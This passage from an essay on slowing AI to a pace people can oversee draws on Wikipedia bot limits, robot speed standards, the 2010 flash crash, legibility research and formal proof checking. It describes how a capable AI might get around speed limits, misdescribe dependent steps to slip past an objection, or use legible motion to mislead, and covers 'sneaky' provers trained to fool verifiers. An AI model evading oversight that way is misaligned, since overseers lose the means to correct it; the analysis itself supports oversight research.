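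No one in these disputes measured whether people catch slow bots sooner. The 2008 complaint suggests that a speed limit does less than one might hope. The faulty bot averaged about eight edits a minute, well under the customary maximum of twenty. At the five a minute that the editor proposed, it would still have made 600 edits in those two hours. A trial limited to 50 edits would have stopped it much earlier. When reviewers are asleep, a cap on actions between reviews protects them better than a cap on actions per hour. Even if 20 reviewers can follow an AI that takes 80 actions an hour, the AI should stop when they go home.

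The argument about undoing edits is good and applies well beyond Wikipedia. Where people can easily and completely reverse a machine's actions, they may as well let it run and fix mistakes afterwards. Wikipedia is about as well suited to this as anything could be, because it keeps every earlier version of every page. The approach is much less suited to an AI that runs an electricity grid, because the effects of a blackout at a hospital can't be undone.

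Wikipedia mostly relies on bot operators to limit their own speed. In 2006, after a new account renamed nearly 100 pages in seven minutes, Simpson proposed in *rate limit edits and moves* that the software enforce a limit. The developers declined the proposal, which would have rejected any renaming beyond one a minute and held edits to one every twenty seconds.

### Robots that work beside people

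Factories leave much less to the operator. The International Organization for Standardization sets the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025). The current edition, published in February 2025, replaced the 2011 edition and incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

The new edition of the industrial robot standards requires every robot installation to have a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to at most 250 millimetres a second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. At that speed a robot arm takes four seconds to cover a metre, which gives a technician time to step back. The limit does not always apply, and ANSI, the American standards institute, lists separate requirements for automatic operation, manual operation at reduced speed and manual operation at high speed.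 Reduced speed is for tasks such as teaching the robot a movement, when somebody has to stand close to it.

For robots that run automatically near people, the standard offers a method called speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track where people are, and the robot slows or stops if anyone comes closer than the protective separation distance, the shortest distance at which it can still stop before touching them. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

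protective distance = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and stops. The person is usually assumed to walk briskly, at 1.6 metres a second. S_r is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while it brakes. C allows for how far an arm or hand can reach into the sensors' field before they detect it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

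Suppose a robot arm moves towards a worker at one metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds. A worker walking at 1.6 metres a second can cover 0.8 metres in that time. Suppose the allowances for late detection and for errors in measuring the worker's and robot's positions add 20 centimetres to the gap the robot must keep. If the arm moved at a quarter of the speed and braked equally hard, braking would take 0.1 seconds.

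| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's approach | 80 cm | 32 cm |
| Arm's travel while reacting | 10 cm | 3 cm |
| Arm's travel while braking | 20 cm | 1 cm |
| Reach and measurement errors | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| Protective distance | 130 cm | 56 cm |

Most of the distance in the first case comes from the worker's own walking. Slowing the arm helps mainly because it then stops sooner, which leaves the worker less time to walk into it. A slow AI agent likewise does less before it stops.

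The formula works even if the worker doesn't understand the robot or isn't looking at it, because sensors track the worker and the distance is large enough for the worst case, in which the worker walks straight at the robot. An AI's overseers could use a similar rule for harms they can measure in advance. For example, officials could forbid a grid AI from running a power line so close to its limit that the line would overload before the AI could react. But they couldn't use such a rule to detect whether the AI had taken over a decision it had promised to leave to them.

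Manufacturers build the limits into the robot's control system, and the standard sets how reliable each safety function has to be. Following the standard is voluntary in the European Union, but BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2* (2025) explains that a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of machinery law. That presumption took effect when the EU listed the new edition in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. The standard covers only workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robots are working adults, so a robot in a shop or a home needs other rules. A robot arm that is harmless when it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a blade. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only a particular application can be shown to be suitable for working with people.

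The effect on production is easier to document than the effect on injuries. Himmelsbach and colleagues write that robots working with people are often much less efficient than robots in ordinary applications. One reason is that most sensors can't tell a worker from a delivery cart, so the robot slows down for both. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, factories typically run such a robot at one constant speed, low enough to allow for the worst possible collision at that workplace. Adjusting the speed limit to where people are recovers some of the lost efficiency. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which a sorting task took 10 percent less time when the safety zones grew and shrank with the speeds of the robot and the worker.

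### Movement that shows its purpose

A worker who can tell what a robot is about to do has less need for a large safety distance. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) studied how a robot's movements could reveal its goal, and distinguished two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the goal. It is legible if observers who don't know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the start of the movement.

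The path people expect a robot to take can conflict with the path that shows its goal early. Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, 60 centimetres in front of a robot arm that will pick up the one on the right. The predictable path is a straight line about 61 centimetres long. Halfway there, the arm is only 5 centimetres to the right of centre, and a person watching can't be sure which cup it is going for. If the arm first swings out 20 centimetres to the right and then comes back in, the person will know much earlier. But anyone who already knew the goal would wonder why the arm was taking such a strange route.

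Dragan and colleagues modelled the observer as someone who assumes the robot doesn't waste effort. For each possible goal, the observer compares the effort of the path so far, plus the best way to finish it, with the effort of going straight there from the start. The more effort the path would waste for a goal, the less likely that goal seems. In the example, passing through the halfway point of the straight path would add 3 centimetres to a trip to the left cup and nothing to a trip to the right one. The swing in the curved path adds 7 centimetres to a trip to the right cup and nearly 18 to a trip to the left one. If each extra centimetre makes a goal a quarter less plausible, an observer halfway through would be about 71 percent sure of the right cup on the straight path and about 96 percent sure on the curved one. A path scores well on legibility if the observer is confident in the true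 goal throughout, with the early moments counting most.

The clarity costs distance. With the swing, the arm travels about 68 centimetres, or 11 percent further.

To test the model, Dragan and colleagues showed people videos of reaching movements and asked them to stop the video once they knew the goal. The experiments supported the prediction that the two properties can contradict each other. A follow-up, *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), found that exaggerating the robot's movements helped novices understand it only up to a point. Beyond that point, the movement confused them and they became significantly less confident about the robot's goal.

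Later researchers have mostly extended the idea to new robots and settings instead of repeating the original experiment, and the quality of their evidence varies. *Through the Clutter* (2024) points out that some methods for generating legible motion were never tested in a user study, and that another was tested only with simulated videos of an uncluttered scene. Its own study put people in front of a real robot and varied the clutter. *Legibot* (2024), on service robots, also used simulated videos, shown from the viewpoints of different observers.

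*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a real robot arm with 15 participants, who shared control of it as it reached for one of two objects close together. The arm moved at no more than 5 centimetres a second, a fifth of the ISO reduced speed. In an earlier simulation, the researchers had paused the robot halfway through its movement and asked people what they thought it was doing. They did not pause the real arm, because stopping it would have disrupted the interaction and created a safety risk. Instead, they asked participants how intuitive its behaviour was and how well they had collaborated with it. Those answers measure whether people felt they understood the robot, which is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct guess about what it was doing.

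*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studied people and robots passing in a hallway. As the title indicates, the benefit of legible motion depended on what the motion was meant to convey and on whether the person was distracted. The researchers had expected people to do better when the robot showed which side it would pass on than when it showed its final destination, since a pedestrian mostly needs to know which way to step.

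An AI could apply this outside robotics by taking a slightly worse route to make its goal obvious early. Before shutting down a power line for repairs, for example, it might move the load off the line in steps over an afternoon, so that engineers could see what was coming and object. The method works only if the real goal is on the list of possible goals that the model's observer chooses from. With two cups on the table, the list is short and complete, but if the robot were really reaching for a switch behind the cups, the observer would become steadily more confident of the wrong answer. A robot could also use the same calculation to choose a path that misleads people.

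### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators investigated, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they published their main findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the CFTC's commissioners, stressed that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. Then one firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. (The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.)

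According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell contracts each minute equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's market volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went through. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If panic pushed trading up to 100,000, the program would sell 9,000, just when buyers were disappearing. One of the official lessons, quoted in *the 2010 flash crash* (2018), was that high volume in a volatile market doesn't necessarily mean there are plenty of buyers.

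FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes the sequence of events. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors trading for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The E-Mini fell 5 percent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. IFM, a financial training institute, explains that traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not carry any of them out. The pause came exactly as the price reached its lowest point of the day. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and the price stabilised.

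The pause lasted five seconds, long enough to read about twenty words, and nobody worked out what was going on in that time. If the pause helped, it did so by letting buy orders accumulate before the next trade could push the price down further. The official report concluded that a pause can give traders time to rethink their strategies and their programs time to reset. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on one pause in one crash, and the price might have started rising anyway.

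Individual shares took longer to recover, and some traded for as little as a penny. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a retrospective from the securities industry's trade association, estimates that about $1 trillion in market value vanished at one point. Traders paused to check their data and assess the situation, and most shares were trading at sensible prices again by about 3:00. The regulators needed nearly five months to work out what had happened in those few minutes, and American prosecutors did not charge a London trader with manipulating the market that day until 2015.

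Slowing only part of the market may have made the disruption worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trade in a share whose price moved too fast, under a rule that no other exchange shared. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported the regulators' hypothesis that this added to the disruption because the other exchanges carried on at full speed. In September 2010 the SEC was still studying how much such measures by individual exchanges had contributed. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in all the connected markets. Limiting AI to a human pace could cause the same problem if one hospital slowed its AI while the suppliers, insurers and other hospitals it dealt with did not.

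The SEC approved the first new limits in June 2010. If a large company's share price moved 10 percent within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading the share for five minutes. According to FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options*, the target was computer-driven trading, since the SEC was not trying to prevent prices from falling. Regulators later replaced this rule with price bands. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and they pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

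Halts can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule. A common explanation is that traders who saw a halt approaching hurried to sell while they still could. AI agents that can see a pause coming may likewise rush to finish what they are doing.

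### What the extra time was for

Wikipedia slows bots partly so that people have time to understand their edits. Factories slow robots to give a worker time to move away or the robot time to stop, and legible movement helps the worker tell what the robot is going to do. Exchanges halt trading to give prices time to recover. The evidence that slowing works is strongest where people don't have to understand the machine. Engineers can calculate how far a robot arm will travel before it stops, and an exchange can see whether prices recover after a halt. Wikipedia's rule is the closest in purpose to limiting AI to a pace people can follow, but its effects are the least well measured.

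The three cases also have an advantage over an agreement with a very capable AI, because somebody other than the machine sets the limit and can enforce it. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who should control the pace of AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that exchanges decide in advance, while everyone is calm, what level will trigger a halt. They compare outside supervision to refereeing in football, where "nobody calls their own fouls".

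The people enforcing the limits in these cases also have more power than the machines they limit. A trading program acts far faster than any person, but it can't complete a trade unless the exchange matches its order with someone else's. A bot can't change an article if Wikipedia's administrators have blocked its account, and a robot arm stops when its controller cuts the power. None of these machines can look for a way around the people in charge. A much more capable AI might find one, so officials could not count on holding it to 80 actions an hour as an exchange holds traders to a five-second pause. They would depend at least partly on the AI's willingness to keep to the limit.

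## What would be given up?

The time that people lose by slowing an AI depends on how much of a project is AI work. Suppose AI work takes up a share p of a project's time, and nothing else can go on while the AI is working. If a limit makes the AI k times slower, the project takes this many times as long as before:

(1 − p) + p × k

A hospital planning a new wing might need 95 days for surveys, meetings and permits, and 5 days for an AI to draw up the plans. The AI's share of the time, p, is then 0.05. If the AI worked 20 times more slowly, the plans would take 100 days and the whole project 195, nearly twice as long as before. If the AI's work had taken up half of the original 100 days, the same slowdown would stretch the project to 1,050 days, 10.5 times as long.

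| AI's share of the time | AI 2 times slower | AI 5 times slower | AI 20 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 4.6 | 18.1 |

Slow permits make the delay a smaller share of the project's total time, but they don't reduce the number of days lost. Slowing the AI by a factor of k adds k − 1 times its original working time, so slowing 5 days of work twentyfold adds 95 days. Only work that runs alongside the AI's can absorb this delay. If builders needed 100 days to clear the site anyway, the AI could spend all 100 on the plans without holding anyone up.

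AI's share of the work will probably grow. If AI took over the hospital's surveys and paperwork too, most of the remaining time would be AI work, and the same limit would delay the project proportionally more. But these losses are relative to an AI without limits. If architects would have needed 300 days for the plans, the hospital would still get them 200 days sooner with the slowed AI than without AI.

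### Fast code and slow releases

In software, AI has already sped up writing code far more than releasing finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces studied.

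Their explanation is that people still do much of the later work, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. At zero, neither could replace any of the other, while at one or above, enough AI output could make up for any shortage of human effort. If the two count equally, and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

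finished output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stayed the same, doubling the amount of code would raise finished output by about 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. Suppose a team's AI writes ten times as much code as the team used to. Halving that amount would reduce finished output by less than 1 percent. Cutting it to a tenth would reduce output by 21 percent, and cutting it to a twentieth would reduce output by 52 percent. On these assumptions, a mild limit would sacrifice almost no output, but the loss would grow steeply once the limit made code the bottleneck.

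The equal weights are only an illustration, and Demirer and colleagues measured what developers gained from AI, which may differ from what they would lose under a limit. They also left out software that companies write for their own use, and could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The human bottleneck may not last, and a firm would gain more from speed if it no longer had to wait for its reviewers. Agents already write entire pull requests, and a firm can ease the bottleneck by reviewing less, as the firm that He and colleagues followed did when its output doubled.

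### Mandatory delays in a simulation

A limit could also slow only a few important steps. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tested this with simulations in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (November 2026). The simulated agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. In the main scenarios there are 100 real hypotheses, ten of which the agent already knows, and 900 useless ones. The value of a real hypothesis depends on which others the agent has accepted, and the agent can test some real hypotheses only after confirming others. It finishes when it has made every improvement available to it.

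Intelligence in this model is the chance that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. The chance is 10 percent for an ordinary agent and 90 percent for a superintelligent one. A test takes either agent one unit of time in digital work and 100 in physical work. Luuk then added mandatory authorization delays to the ten hypotheses that the most others depended on. The delays made each of these take 20 times as long to test in digital work and five times as long in physical work. The table gives the average time to finish over 100 runs.

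| Type of work | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Superintelligent agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no delays | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no delays | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The delay formula helps to explain these results. In digital work, the superintelligent agent took 4.9 times as long with the delays as without them, as it would if a limit slowed about a fifth of its work twentyfold. The ordinary agent took 1.6 times as long, which corresponds to slowing about 3 percent of its work by the same factor. The ordinary agent spends most of its time on useless hypotheses, which need no authorization, so the delays make up a smaller share of its total time. It still lost more time than the superintelligent agent, about 56 units against 41.

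Luuk also derived a ceiling on the advantage. If a share r of the available hypotheses would lead to an improvement, the superintelligent agent finds the next one faster by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1 × r) / (0.1 + 0.9 × r)

The factor is only 1.7 when half of the hypotheses are good, because random guesses usually work too, but it approaches nine when hardly any are good. In this model, greater intelligence helps an agent avoid bad hypotheses but never makes a test faster.

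Luuk wants such delays because they reduce a dangerous agent's advantage. That reduction is a drawback for people who want the AI's help, but a bearable one in this case, since the superintelligent agent with delays still finished sooner than the ordinary agent without them. Slowing every step would be a much bigger drawback. If each of the superintelligent agent's digital tests took 20 times as long, it would need about 210 units instead of 51.5, and an ordinary agent without limits would finish in less than half of those 210 units.

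We can't predict from these figures how much would be lost under a real limit. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration, not an empirical model of AI systems in use, and chose the number and length of the delays. In the model, authorization is never refused. The agent also cannot invent a faster test, learn about several hypotheses from one experiment or make discoveries by reasoning alone. A very capable AI that could do these things would be more useful than the model allows, so more would be lost by slowing it.

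### The cost of being understood

Even when there is plenty of time, limits on complexity may rule out the best way to do something because it is too complicated for people to follow. An AI that manages a family's savings might earn 5 percent a year from forty linked accounts and 4.8 percent from a plan the family could understand. On savings of $100,000, the simpler plan would leave the family about $10,000 worse off after twenty years. In Conitzer's stories about ants, the only cure for a fungus is beyond the ants' understanding, so a limit of this kind would mean losing the colony.

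The closest measurements concern AI's written work, and how much worse a model does when it has to solve problems in a way that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used two OpenAI language models of very different sizes. The large one, the prover, solved grade-school maths problems, and the small one, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. The training went in rounds:

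1. The researchers trained the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. They added the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the verifier's training for the next round, so that old tricks stopped working.

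The helpful prover gradually learned to write solutions that a much weaker model could tell apart from wrong ones made to look right. The researchers tested whether people could follow them too by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They also trained a prover only to get correct answers, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging such highly optimized solutions. They judged solutions produced after prover-verifier training about as accurately as the original model's.

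The prover with checkable solutions solved about 60 percent of the problems, against 80 percent for the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax", but suspect they overstated it because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, whereas people often work on scrap paper and write up the solution afterwards.

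Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver was right 57.0 percent of the time, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time. A single prover that did both jobs was right 22.3 percent of the time. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also point out that their single prover had no chance to reason before it wrote its proof, which may account for part of its poor result.

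Translation may sacrifice little on a maths problem, because the checker needs to know only whether the answer is right. But officials overseeing a power-grid AI want to know what an action is for. A translator could write a clear and correct argument that shutting down a power line is safe, without mentioning that the AI chose that line to decide which region would go short of electricity.

Researchers have since measured how much performance models lose when their reasoning is kept readable, and the losses are mostly small. The Chinese model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mixed languages as it reasoned. When its developers rewarded a smaller version for keeping to one language, that version did about as well in maths and slightly worse in programming. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), restricting a model to Chinese lowered its accuracy on one set of maths problems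 by 5.6 percentage points but helped on another test.

The main drawback of readable reasoning may be its length rather than lower accuracy. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow. They then trained it further, rewarding reasoning that revealed more about its final output. On science questions, this recovered 56 percent of the lost quality and gave up only about 20 percent of the savings in length. On competition maths, it recovered 24 percent and gave up about 28 percent. They report the model's performance on two tests, and it stayed the same or improved on both. Another AI model scored the reasoning, so the quality figures do not measure how well people understood it.

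Fuller explanations take longer to review. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the opening parts of 12 stronger models' reasoning and recorded how often they could finish the problem correctly. The more accurate models tended to leave less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but second to last for helpfulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came joint third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The model in second place for helpfulness wrote an average of 5,716 tokens per problem, which a person would need about 18 minutes to read. A model in seventh place wrote 686, or about two minutes' reading. Officials who asked for fuller explanations could therefore get an AI that was easier to follow step by step but took them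 longer to review.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) also proved, in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, that some loss is unavoidable for models trained with rewards for correct answers. For any limit on how far a model's language may drift from human language, a looser limit would allow a higher score. The proof does not establish how much higher, so the loss could be a tiny fraction of a percent on some tasks and large on others. Their definition of drift also covers the final answers, so a model can drift just by becoming more certain of the right answer than people are. They respond that on tasks people usually get wrong, a model that reasons just as people do and still answers correctly must be using the words in a different sense.

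Outsiders can't easily measure what would be lost by limiting the strongest commercial models, because many of their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The developers can measure it. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests that a company might turn down a slight gain in capability that made a model's reasoning much less legible, though this is one of many considerations and others may override it.

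### Late treatments and faster rivals

When slower AI delays a medical treatment, patients can die waiting for it. According to Luuk, a new drug takes days to weeks to synthesize, weeks to months to test for toxicity, and years to go through clinical trials. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including six months of AI work. An AI three times slower would add a year, and one 20 times slower would add nine and a half years. If the drug would save 10,000 people a year, a one-year delay would mean 10,000 more deaths, which faster work later could not reverse. Delays also add up when discoveries build on each other. If each of three successive discoveries takes a year longer, the third arrives three years late.

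Rivals who don't slow down can also make the limits a disadvantage, even where nobody needs the work quickly. A freight company that limited its AI to 20 offers an hour so that its managers could follow them would lose customers to a competitor whose AI answered every request within a second. In Luuk's model, an ordinary agent without limits beats a superintelligent agent that takes 20 times as long over every step, so a company or country that limited its AI could fall behind even if that AI were the better one.

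How far an organization falls behind by slowing its AI depends on how much speed matters in its work. If AI raises a rival's commits by 180 percent but its releases by only 30 percent, a software company that slows its own AI loses much less ground than the difference in commits would imply. In share trading, a firm that is a thousandth of a second late may get nothing. A grid AI that took 80 actions an hour would be nearly useless against an attacker whose agents took one every second. If every competitor had to keep to the same limit, none would gain an advantage from speed, but a national law does not bind foreign companies, and laws do little to restrain criminals.

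Competition also gives people a reason to relax limits they have already accepted. Luuk warns of commercial pressure to let agents do more and an incentive to weaken approvals that cause delay. People can gradually undo a limit without deciding to abandon it. If officials allowed a grid AI 10 percent more actions each year, it would be taking more than twice as many after eight years, though each increase would have seemed harmless. The officials would notice the limit's drawbacks every day but might never learn of a breach it had prevented.

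People can also lose sight of what a limit is for, as in the disputes over Wikipedia's bots. Officials could guard against both problems by tying the limit to the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The AI could then speed up as people became better at following it, but a rival's progress would not be a reason to raise the limit.

### Ways to lose less

People would give up less if the limits covered only some domains. Under European law, an agent's legal duties already depend on the domain it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. An agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, while one that answers customers and processes refunds generally doesn't, unless it plays a part in decisions about credit or insurance. Work outside the chosen domains would not count toward p in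 the delay formula.

Research could also run at full speed outside the human domain. An AI might search for new drugs in simulations and closed laboratories without a speed limit, and slow down only when it dealt with patients, doctors and regulators. If two weeks of its six months of work took place in the human domain, slowing only those two weeks twentyfold would delay the drug by 38 weeks, whereas slowing all six months would delay it by nine and a half years. This resembles Kim and Lee's division of labour, in which one model solves the problem however it can and another makes the solution easy to check.

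Under this arrangement, the AI might come back with 1,000 promising drugs, but people would still need time to understand them, unless a computer could check the result, as it can with a formal proof. People would also have to accept activity they could not watch. Full speed helps less when experiments take time. In Luuk's physical scenario without delays, even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital scenario.

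A third possibility, inside the human domain, is for the AI to hold only the steps that depend on an action officials have questioned or not yet understood, and carry on with the rest. Suppose a grid AI is replacing a substation. It orders a transformer, which takes 60 days to arrive, and plans to move the area's load onto neighbouring lines. An official wants eight days to study the plan for the load. If the AI stopped everything, including the order, the substation would be eight days late. If it held only the transfer of the load and the shutdown that follows, the substation would not be delayed, because the transformer would not have arrived yet.

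Luuk's simulations probably overstate how much delays would slow an AI that works this way. The superintelligent agent in the model puts off the steps that need authorization and does quicker ones first, but it can't do anything else while it waits for an answer. A real AI could use that time, but it would gain little if nearly everything depended on the contested action, which is why Luuk placed the delays on the hypotheses with the most dependents.

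Somebody also has to know which steps depend on which. The AI would usually know best, but an AI that wanted to get around an objection could describe a dependent step as independent. To check, officials could pick a few of the steps still under way and ask an engineer whether each would make sense if they refused the contested action. Continuing with other steps can also make the contested action harder to refuse. Once the region has paid for a transformer that is useless without the new plan for the load, an official may feel obliged to approve the plan. The AI should therefore also hold any step that would be expensive to undo or would go to waste if the officials said no. Here that includes the transformer order, so the substation would be eight days late after all.

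## Could an AI's conduct be checked without slowing it?

People would not have to accept these delays if they could check a fast AI's work without following each step. Checking is often much easier than doing. Someone with pencil and paper might need an afternoon to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 1,022,117, but anyone given 1,009 and 1,013 can multiply them in a minute to check the answer. If officials could check a grid AI's work as easily, they would have little reason to limit it to 80 actions an hour.

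### Proof

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier tests a much stronger prover with questions that the prover can answer reliably only if its claim is true. Suppose the grid AI claims that the oil in two transformers differs, but no engineer can detect a difference. An engineer puts a sample from each into identical jars, takes them out of the AI's sight and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. The engineer then shows the AI the jars and asks whether they were swapped. If the oil is the same in both, the AI can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the engineer can be almost certain that the samples differ, even without knowing how.

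Such a test has to be complete, which means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It also has to be sound, which means that no prover, however clever, can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest computing power can check a huge range of claims this way, including some that would take a computer longer than the age of the universe to work out. But the engineer with the jars has learned only that the oil differs, so the test wouldn't support a further claim by the AI that one of the transformers is about to fail.

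In 2026 mathematicians began, on a very large scale, to rely on checking proofs without following them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. People used to write the proofs, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof was 13 million lines long and written in Lean, the proof-checking system most popular with mathematicians.

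On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at one line a second would take more than two years of full-time work.

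The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took a day to check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified on 21 November that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists one checker that took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a powerful machine and another that took about 28 minutes.

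Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, is still a draft and relies on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove outright. Within five days Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, which would still take 21 hours to read at a line a second. Wiener argued that criticism depends on understanding, but here people could rule out a mistake before they understood the argument, because the question was exact enough for a program to settle.

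The checkers themselves can have bugs. In July 2026 a bug led Lean to accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator de Moura (2026), explains that an out-of-date version of an independent checker accepted it too, because of a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the additional checkers they have since included. One comes with a proof of its own consistency, and Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under heavy supervision. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, says in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had told it to. Officials who relied on proofs could probably manage the risk of bugs by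 using several checkers from different teams.

It is harder to be sure that the computer has checked the right statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A formal version that allows zero looks much the same but is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. A person would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what is proved by another AI-made proof, of the classification of finite simple groups. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, takes two lines to state in Mathlib.

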